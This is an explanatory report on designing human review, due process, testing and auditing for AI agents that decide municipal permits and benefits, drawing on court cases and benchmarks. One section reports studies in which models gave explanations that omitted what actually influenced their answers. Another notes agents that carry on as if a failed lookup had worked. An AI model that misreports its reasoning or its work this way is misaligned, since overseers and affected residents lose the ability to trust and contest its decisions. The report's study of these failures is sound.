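Studies disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many participants in the nine were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks they had no stake in. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. A permit reviewer is such an expert, but by her twentieth routine file of the day she may be about as uninterested in the task as those online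 workers were.

Even attentive experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. If review at the permit desk also caught 44 percent of errors, the threshold would be about 4.5 percent.

### Remedies compared

In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) finds that federal guidance is beginning to take a more useful approach than simply requiring a human in the loop. Under that approach, agencies should design how officials work with an algorithm's output. The table lists five ways a permit desk could do this, with invented figures for staff time.

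| Remedy | Staff time a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records the key facts before seeing the agent's | 125 hours, at 5 minutes for each of 1,500 cases | Easy to skip on a busy day |
| Planted errors | 33 hours, for 50 files | Gives only a rough estimate |
| Limit of ten cases a day per reviewer | None on most days; a second reviewer in busy months | Longer waits if nobody is free |
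| Tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent | A few hours a month | Does not show who was right |
| Deciding the random share without the agent's help | 150 hours for 225 cases, part of the original 1,000 | Uses skilled staff on easy cases |

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding the whole case first would use up most of the time that the agent's preparation saves. A fence reviewer could instead read just the height and the distance to the lot line off the drawing and enter them before seeing the agent's figures. This would take a few minutes and catch most misread drawings, but not a wrong interpretation of the rule, so cases that depend on interpretation should reach her without a recommendation.

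Planted errors measure d directly. Someone adds test files with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue, set up so that they cannot produce a real permit, and counts how many she corrects. If she corrects 22 of 50, the estimate is 44 percent, but the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 58 percent. That range would put the escalation threshold between 3.4 and 6.7 percent. Staff should know that test files exist, but not which ones, and managers should use the results to fix the process before they use them to grade individuals.

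The argument for limiting reviewers' workload is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. Rejecting an agent's answer should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much a reviewer's effort can matter. It reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked short financial summaries, some with one wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the companies' accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. People may respond differently to extra checking time, but they also cannot find errors in material they don't check.

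Override rates are easy to collect and easy to misread. The rate at which Aventura's officers rejected red-light images helped persuade a court that their review was real, but such a rate is a poor measure of accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrules 50. The number of overrides matches the number of errors, but if only 20 of the recommendations she overruled were wrong, she has missed 30 errors and added 30 of her own. A rate near zero is still a useful warning, as is a median review time of 40 seconds.

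Checking a sample of the cases where the agent and the reviewer agreed can reveal mistakes that both made. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends this check, with the AI's verdict hidden from the person doing it.

Reviewers also need to handle ordinary cases to stay good at the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might explain part of the drop.

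In Gan and Gan's model, a better automatic checker can leave staff less able to catch errors when it fails. In their numerical illustration, an organization with the most informative checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but its staff do no routine practice and catch 21.5 percent when it fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the same loss of skill is plausible at a permit desk whose agent handles every simple fence application for three years and then goes offline. Training staff at that point would be too late for the cases already in the queue.

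Some regulators require practice for this reason. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. At the permit desk, the random share can also keep staff in practice if they decide those cases from scratch. Two reviewers would each get about nine ordinary applications a month.

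### Review with enough time and evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) offers the strongest support for the view that human review can work if an institution designs it properly. The paper studies debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles, where most defendants never respond and the court can rule for the creditor by default. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for default judgment, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages.

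Unaided review missed many errors. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, Worledge and colleagues found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32 percent had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment.

The researchers built an assistant that reports whether each requirement is met and highlights the supporting passage in the original file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. On one requirement, proof of the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, they made 62 percent fewer errors. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most.

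The gains were largest when a reviewer had to search many pages for a specific fact that she could verify once she saw it. Much permit work involves this kind of search, but deciding whether a bar suits its neighbors is a different kind of task, and the study gives no reason to expect similar gains there.

The students also had better conditions than most public employees. They worked from an explicit checklist, had up to ten minutes for each case, and knew they were in a study. Few of the files had serious defects, so the results are better evidence of overall accuracy than of how well reviewers catch the worst cases. Nobody has shown that reviewers would stay as careful after a year with an assistant that is usually right.

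Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and to get public approval for the plan, before relying on it. A city could do this by planting errors during a trial and giving the council the results along with the staffing budget. The council needs the budget because longer reviews can add many staff hours. The Los Angeles court's staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, which take 2,000 hours at four minutes each. At the study's ten-minute limit, they would take 5,000 hours. Even if the assistant saved a quarter of that time, the court would need nearly twice the hours it spends now.

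## Giving notice, reasons and an appeal

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes wrongly refuse an application. The applicant is often best placed to notice, since she knows, for example, how high her fence will be, but she can point out the mistake only if the city tells her what it decided and why. In the United States this is partly a constitutional matter, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states, and therefore cities, to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. When a city decides against someone, it usually owes her notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a chance to answer and an impartial decider.

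"Property" here includes benefits and jobs that the law entitles people to keep while they meet the conditions. For example, the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held that a claimant in Washington State had a protected interest in supplemental unemployment benefits. Permit applicants are less certain to have one. An applicant can argue that she is entitled to the permit once she meets the rules if the decision is ministerial, but she often has no protected interest if it is discretionary. Courts disagree about whether people have a protected interest in something they have applied for but not yet received. State and local law usually gives permit applicants notice and an appeal whether or not they have a protected interest.

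### The Mathews test

How much procedure a city owes depends on the decision. In 1976, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong result under the current procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including what those safeguards would cost

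George Eldridge's disability benefits were stopped, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that a later hearing was enough, partly because a person who won it received full back payment. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials in New York stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited.

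If a city let an agent refuse fence permits and cut a rent benefit, with no automatic escalation to staff, the test would probably give different results for the two decisions.

| | Refusing a fence permit | Cutting a rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Usually a few weeks' delay | Rent money, and possibly the home |
| Risk of error | Low if one clear measurement settles the case | Higher, because incomes change and records lag behind |
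| Value of more procedure | A second look at the drawing settles most disputes | A conversation can reveal facts that no record contains |
| Government's interest | Quick decisions and safe construction | Limited funds, and the cost of paying during an appeal |
| Likely minimum | Written reasons and a prompt appeal afterwards | Written reasons and a chance to answer before the cut |

Invented figures show why. A half-hour call with the resident before each adverse decision costs $30 in staff time. The agent is wrong in 10 percent of these cases, and the call corrects half of its errors. If a wrong refusal costs a fence owner $300, the call prevents an average loss of $15. If a wrong cut costs a tenant $400 a month for three months, the call prevents an average loss of $60, before counting any eviction. Judges don't do this arithmetic, and they also consider harms that are hard to price. But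 written reasons cost very little when the facts are already in the agent's record, so even a fence refusal should include them.

### Secret scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on students' test results. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores and kept its method secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

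The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district did not check the scores either. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the software than any teacher would get. When teachers asked why the district could not recalculate a score, it said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

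The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director but could not have their samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. The Houston district argued that due process could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said the remedy was to overturn the district's policy while keeping the trade secrets protected.

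The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim about procedure but did not finally decide it. It ruled for the district on their other claims, including the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational. It said the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The parties settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the AFT, the union's national organization, the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not independently test.

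A city that buys an agent could face the same problem as Houston. Seeing the vendor's code would not help much, because nobody can recompute a language model's output by hand. A refusal is safer if it is based on facts the resident can check, such as a height on her own drawing.

### Unexplained cuts in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs on a form, and software turns the answers into a yearly budget. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments.

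When Idaho reduced people's budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. The new form let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. An assessor who had relied on another person's comments could tick the box without mentioning them, so the recipient would not know what to dispute.

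The court also found that the software was unreliable enough to violate due process. The state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 of them to build the software. State officials estimated that the budgets would be too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants, but they had never checked the actual number. While the state still offered human reconsideration, 62 percent of reconsidered budgets increased. People who ask for reconsideration are more likely than others to have a bad budget, so the 62 percent is not the overall error rate.

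With that many mistakes, people needed a good way to appeal but did not have one. They had to show that "health and safety" required more money, but no rule defined the phrase. The state did not tell them why they had lost the first review. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. It also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because of the publisher's copyright. The hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget.

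The court gave the state 90 days to produce plans for fixing these problems. The state had to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, define "health and safety" in writing, improve the software and test it regularly. It also had to find each participant a suitable person who had committed to helping with the appeal. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

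### False debts in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling, describes how the plaintiffs alleged it worked. When records did not match, MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not mention the mismatch. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and offered answers such as "I needed the money". The questionnaire went to online accounts that many people no longer used. MiDAS recorded fraud if claimants gave certain answers or did not reply within ten days. They then owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made these findings without any human involvement.

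Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding too late. The state auditor found that the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered.

The number of people wrongly accused is uncertain. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency announced that it was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed only 47.5 percent of those it had finished that year. If that rate held for all 28,000, the two reviews together would have identified about 34,000 wrong findings.

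In 2019, a court allowed the Cahoo plaintiffs to pursue their due process claim against agency staff. In 2023, the same court ruled against them because they had not shown that the remaining supervisors had violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The state case ended better for the people accused. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people in his position could sue the state for damages.

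A $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). More than 3,000 people could share it, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). That is far fewer than the number of wrong fraud findings, partly because a filing deadline limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022).

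Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks, but the government averaged their yearly income from tax records, a method that Information Age's *Crude and cruel* calls flawed. For example, a worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she properly claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every two weeks, so she would appear to have hidden income for six months. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before. MiDAS allegedly used a similar method, spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter.

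Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero the debts that relied on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's media statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

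MiDAS followed logic trees and Robodebt relied on an average, so neither was an AI agent. In both schemes, officials treated a mismatch as proof and left the claimant to disprove it. An agent could do better by asking an employer about a mismatch before anyone accused the claimant. It could also do worse by writing a detailed and convincing letter about a debt for which the city has no evidence. A city should require evidence for every fact its rule depends on, and never let an agent count silence as an admission.

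### European and UK rules

The EU restriction on solely automated decisions with significant effects comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 allows such decisions when a law authorizes them, which is the exception Sweden used, when they are necessary for a contract, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. City governments will mostly need the exception for decisions authorized by law.

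An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the factors, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. In February 2025 the court added, in an Austrian case, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

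By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to refuse a permit could count as the decision if the reviewer almost always follows it. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate organizations, and a court might see less need for this reading when one city both runs the agent and makes the decision.

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR and has now relaxed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". An organization may make significant decisions this way if it has a lawful basis and does four things:

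- gives people information about the decisions
- lets them make representations
- lets them obtain human intervention
- lets them contest the decisions

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records, so a council will find it easier to automate decisions about parking permits than about disability payments. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

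In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, published the draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The draft excludes systems that only apply rules set by a person, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. At a permit desk, that could exclude a program that compares a height with a limit, but probably not an agent that reads the height off a drawing. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

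LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard that data protection law may require. A council that relies on a hurried signature could fail on both, because the signature would not take the decision outside the automated-decision rules and the council would probably not have set up the safeguards those rules require.

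### Taking the reasons from the record

English law does not always require reasons for a decision, but fairness often does. In *AI in local decision-making*, Cordingley (2026) advises that councils should be able to explain what a tool did, what data it used and what part its output played in a decision, even if an official formally made it. Oversimplifying the explanation is also risky because it can misrepresent the tool's role.

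The hypothetical permit desk can meet this standard if it collects the reasons while the agent works. Suppose an applicant wants to build a seven-foot fence. The agent extracts the facts, the permit system compares them with the rule sheet and holds the application, and a reviewer decides. The record then contains these invented entries:

| Part of the reasons | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Height is seven feet | Applicant's drawing, page 2 |
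| Fact | Fence is in the back yard, inside the lot lines | Drawing, page 1, and parcel map |
| Rule | Six-foot limit | City code, section 17.40, and rule sheet 1.0 |
| Application of the rule | Height is one foot over the limit | Permit system's comparison, March 10 |
| Human check | Height matches the drawing | Lena Ortiz, plan reviewer, March 12 |

A template can turn these entries into a notice. Before sending it, staff can change the height to six feet in a test copy and run the comparison again. If the system still holds the application, the notice is missing a reason. This test works because ordinary code applied the rule. If the model itself had judged the fence "unsuitable", the record would show its answer but not necessarily what led to it, and the reviewer would have to decide the case and write her own reasons.

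### Explanations that a model writes afterwards

The agent's explanation of a result, if pasted into the letter, might not describe the process that produced the result. The explanation will usually be clear and plausible, but the model generates it as new text from the case file and the outcome.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

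Another Anthropic study that year, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested whether the reasoning that models write before answering mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Similarly, an agent deciding on a fence permit might be influenced by a well-known contractor's letterhead but discuss only the fence's height in its explanation.

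These percentages show that a sensible explanation is poor evidence of what influenced the model. They are not estimates of how often a current agent would give a misleading explanation, because the models are now old and the hints were artificial.

Where anyone can verify the facts and the rule leaves no choice, a city can fairly argue that an agent's explanation needs only to justify the result under the law. A seven-foot fence is over the limit whatever influenced the model. A legal justification isn't enough for discretionary decisions, where an improper influence could change the outcome and a fluent explanation could hide it. A human reviewer who dislikes an applicant can also write a proper refusal, and courts mostly judge the reasons she gives, not her private thoughts. But an appeal board can at least question her about what she considered, while questioning the agent would only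 produce more text of the same kind.

### A sample refusal notice

The invented notice below uses the record of the seven-foot fence.

> We have refused your application for a seven-foot fence at 12 Alder Street. Section 17.40 of the city code limits back-yard fences to six feet, and page 2 of your drawing shows a height of seven feet. An AI system read your drawing, and Lena Ortiz, a plan reviewer, checked the height and made the decision. If you lower the fence to six feet, you can send us a new drawing by May 14, 2027, without paying another fee. If you think we are wrong, you can call Ms. Ortiz at the permit desk for a free copy of your file, or ask the board of appeals for a hearing by April 14.

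Nobody who worked on the case should sit on the board, and unlike Idaho's hearing officers, the board should be able to replace the decision. The city should send the notice by mail as well as email, because people may not see a message sent to an old account. If the decision cuts a benefit, the city should send the notice before the payment changes and state whether payments continue during an appeal.

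### Telling residents about the agent

Residents seem to want disclosure even when nothing has gone wrong. In a survey by PayIt, nearly 90 percent of respondents said local governments should always disclose their use of AI, and only 32 percent would let an AI agent handle government services for them, Planetizen reports. PayIt sells digital services to governments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The answers also don't show whether people would read a disclosure or act on it.

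A general statement that the city "may use AI" would satisfy the wording of that question but not help anyone challenge a decision. The sample notice instead identifies which step the software performed and who checked it. An approval letter can do the same in one sentence and give a number to call if the permit describes the wrong fence. Neighbors receive neither the notice nor the letter, so the city should also publish the grant of authority and tell them how to object to a permit the agent has issued.

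## Testing before launch, auditing afterwards and switching off

The city has to measure how often the fence agent gets a permit wrong, and should start before any resident depends on its decisions. The published grant of authority lists what the agent may do, but not how often it makes mistakes. Testing can go through four stages, each of which exposes more people to those mistakes.

### From old files to full use

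In a replay, the agent decides closed cases in a copy of the permit system, after staff remove the old decisions and any notes that reveal them. In a silent run, the agent processes live applications while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its answers. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old files, such as a parcel map that fails at busy times. A limited launch gives the agent real authority over a few cases, like the 500 plain fences in the invented grant. In full use, the agent decides all the cases the city intends to delegate to it, and staff check samples.

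The limits below are invented for the hypothetical desk.

| Stage | Needed to move up | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1,000 closed cases | No more than 12 wrong approvals | A thirteenth, or answers that often change when staff rerun the same file |
| Silent run on 300 live applications | No more wrong approvals than staff made on the same applications | A kind of error the replay missed, or an attempt to go outside the grant |
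| Limited launch, with staff rechecking all 500 approvals | No more than four wrong approvals, and no backlog of escalated cases | A fifth wrong approval, or one that endangers someone |
| Full use, with staff rechecking 300 cases a year | No higher stage; the city decides whether to renew the grant | Too many errors in the sample, a new model version, or an error that endangers someone |

At four plain fence applications a day, the silent run would take about 15 weeks. The city should set its limits before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced a launch date could easily find a reason to accept a thirteenth error.

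### What a sample can prove

Suppose the agent reaches full use and decides 4,500 cases a year alone. Staff draw 300 of them at random and decide them again, which takes 200 hours and costs $12,000. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. So if staff find no errors, the city can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent, or 45 wrong decisions a year. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit, but only when the sample contains no errors.

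| Errors found in 300 | Error rate could be as high as | Wrong decisions in 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 45 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 71 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 94 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 115 |

These are the highest error rates consistent with the sample at 95 percent confidence. The best estimate is lower, at 1 percent for three errors in 300.

If reviews catch every error, the desk's threshold for escalation is 2 percent. To be confident that the agent's error rate is below that, the city can accept at most one error in a sample of 300. An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time would pass that test only about one time in five. In a sample of 1,000, the limit is 12 errors, and the same agent would pass about four times in five. However, the larger sample costs $40,000. A reasonable compromise is to start with 300 cases and add 700 if staff find two or more errors.

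All this assumes that the staff who recheck cases notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2 percent, rather than 1, even when they find no errors in a sample of 300. The staff should decide each case from the original documents without seeing the agent's answer.

Spreading the sample over the year gives 25 cases a month, which is too few to measure a low error rate but enough to notice a sudden failure. If a fault raised the error rate to 20 percent, a month's sample would almost certainly include at least one error. At 5 percent, the chance of finding one would be 72 percent.

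Any small group the agent might treat differently, such as people who apply in Spanish or owners who submit hand-drawn plans, needs its own sample. Suppose 90 of the 4,500 applications are in Spanish. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 39 percent. Staff could instead check all 90 for $3,600.

### Past decisions as an answer key

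A replay uses the city's past decisions as the answer key, but some of those decisions were wrong. If staff made mistakes in 3 percent of the 1,000 old files, a perfect agent would appear to have made 30 errors, and one that repeated every staff mistake would look flawless. Tests designed by professionals can have faulty answer keys too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for a well-known test of customer-service agents, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

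When the agent's answer differs from the old decision, two reviewers should decide the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. Reviewing 60 such files costs $4,800. The reviewers should also check some files where the two answers agree. Some old decisions may have been made under rules that have since changed, so staff have to mark the ones that would be different today.

### How reliably agents follow written rules

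Published benchmarks can't replace a city's own test. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 benchmark papers for tests that were realistic, specific to the public sector and concerned with process, and that reported measures suited to government. No benchmark met all of these criteria, but the recent ones can still help a city decide what to test.

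Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim under a written policy. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on single attempts, at 66.5 percent, but completed only 47.5 percent of the tasks correctly all 20 times. The corresponding figures for Kimi-K3 were 57.4 and 17.6 percent.

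Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If they had been spread evenly, it would have completed almost none of the tasks 20 times in a row. This concentration helps a city, because a replay can identify the kinds of case an agent regularly gets wrong and the grant can exclude them. Qwen3.8-27B was much more erratic. It succeeded at least once on 89 percent of tasks but every time on only 11 percent, so running each old file once would reveal little about such a model. Most failures in the study involved tools. For example, an agent would fail to recover from an unsuccessful lookup and sometimes carry on as if it had worked. A city can test for this by making the parcel map fail on purpose.

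Agents also struggle to find the right rule. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a banking test in which agents have to search about 700 policy documents for the rules that apply to 97 tasks. Published results for leading models had been around 25 percent on a single attempt. The top score listed by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarker, is now 51.3 percent, by Qwen3.8 Max. An agent with a one-page rule sheet has an easier job, but one that has to search a whole municipal code may not.

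An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded outcomes and procedures separately on 120 customer-service tasks. Across seven models, 69.3 percent of runs produced the right outcome, but only 13.8 percent also followed the required procedure. For government benefits, the figures were 84.3 and 4.3 percent. In one example, an agent files a bank dispute correctly but never tells the customer that they must confirm it in writing. The grading was strict, since a single missed step failed the run. It also relied partly on a language model whose verdicts matched an expert's 88 percent of the time. Even so, a permit desk that checks only whether its permits are correct could miss hundreds of letters that leave out the right to appeal.

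Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested the strongest models now available, so current agents may do better.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) offers a test that a public body can run on its own records before it buys an agent. The researchers put ten older models in four simulated public-service offices, including one allocating a participatory budget. With open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 97 percent of runs but produced a document or chose a task in only 19 percent. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, 86 percent of runs produced something, but only half read the records first. City staff should therefore check the log to confirm that the agent opened the drawing before it reported a height.

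### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version the city tested. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, where a requirement applies unless an exception holds, and a further condition can cancel the exception. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented spacecraft law. They ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. By the arithmetic used for a clean sample, the chance of a right answer was below about 4.2 percent, so retrying was unlikely to help.

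By April, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The model could also get worse without a change of name. Simpson and colleagues' company sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in stressing the problem.

A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.4 percent of single attempts and the later GPT-6 Astra on 58.3 percent. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the software around a model, while keeping the model the same, alters its compliance with banking rules.

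The permit desk should therefore rerun the replay whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or set of instructions. Two versions that each get 990 of 1,000 files right may fail on different files, so the desk needs to compare more than averages. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task to find what has improved or got worse. The desk can do the same, and can rerun 50 of the files every Monday to catch unannounced changes. Its contract should also require the old version to remain available until the new one passes. Kozachek and Srivastava had to switch models partway through their study because their provider no longer offered Claude Sonnet 4.

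### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a scoring model to select welfare applications for investigation. It was not an AI agent, and officials still made the final decisions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. A high score sent the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

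To judge fairness, Amsterdam compared the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the system, calculated several other measures for the original model. In the table, "blameless" means the application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
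| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of blameless applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Blameless, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. If the groups' true rates of serious errors differ, no adjustment can make all of these measures equal, so the city had to choose which ones to prioritize.

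The city then tried the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. For example, they gave less weight to past cases that had warranted investigation and involved people with non-Western nationalities. The gap nearly disappeared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) supports the general concern. In its simulations, reweighting did the most harm to small groups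 where the outcome was more common, and this harm did not show up in overall accuracy.

In a 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, it flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. With so few applications, chance may explain part of these gaps.

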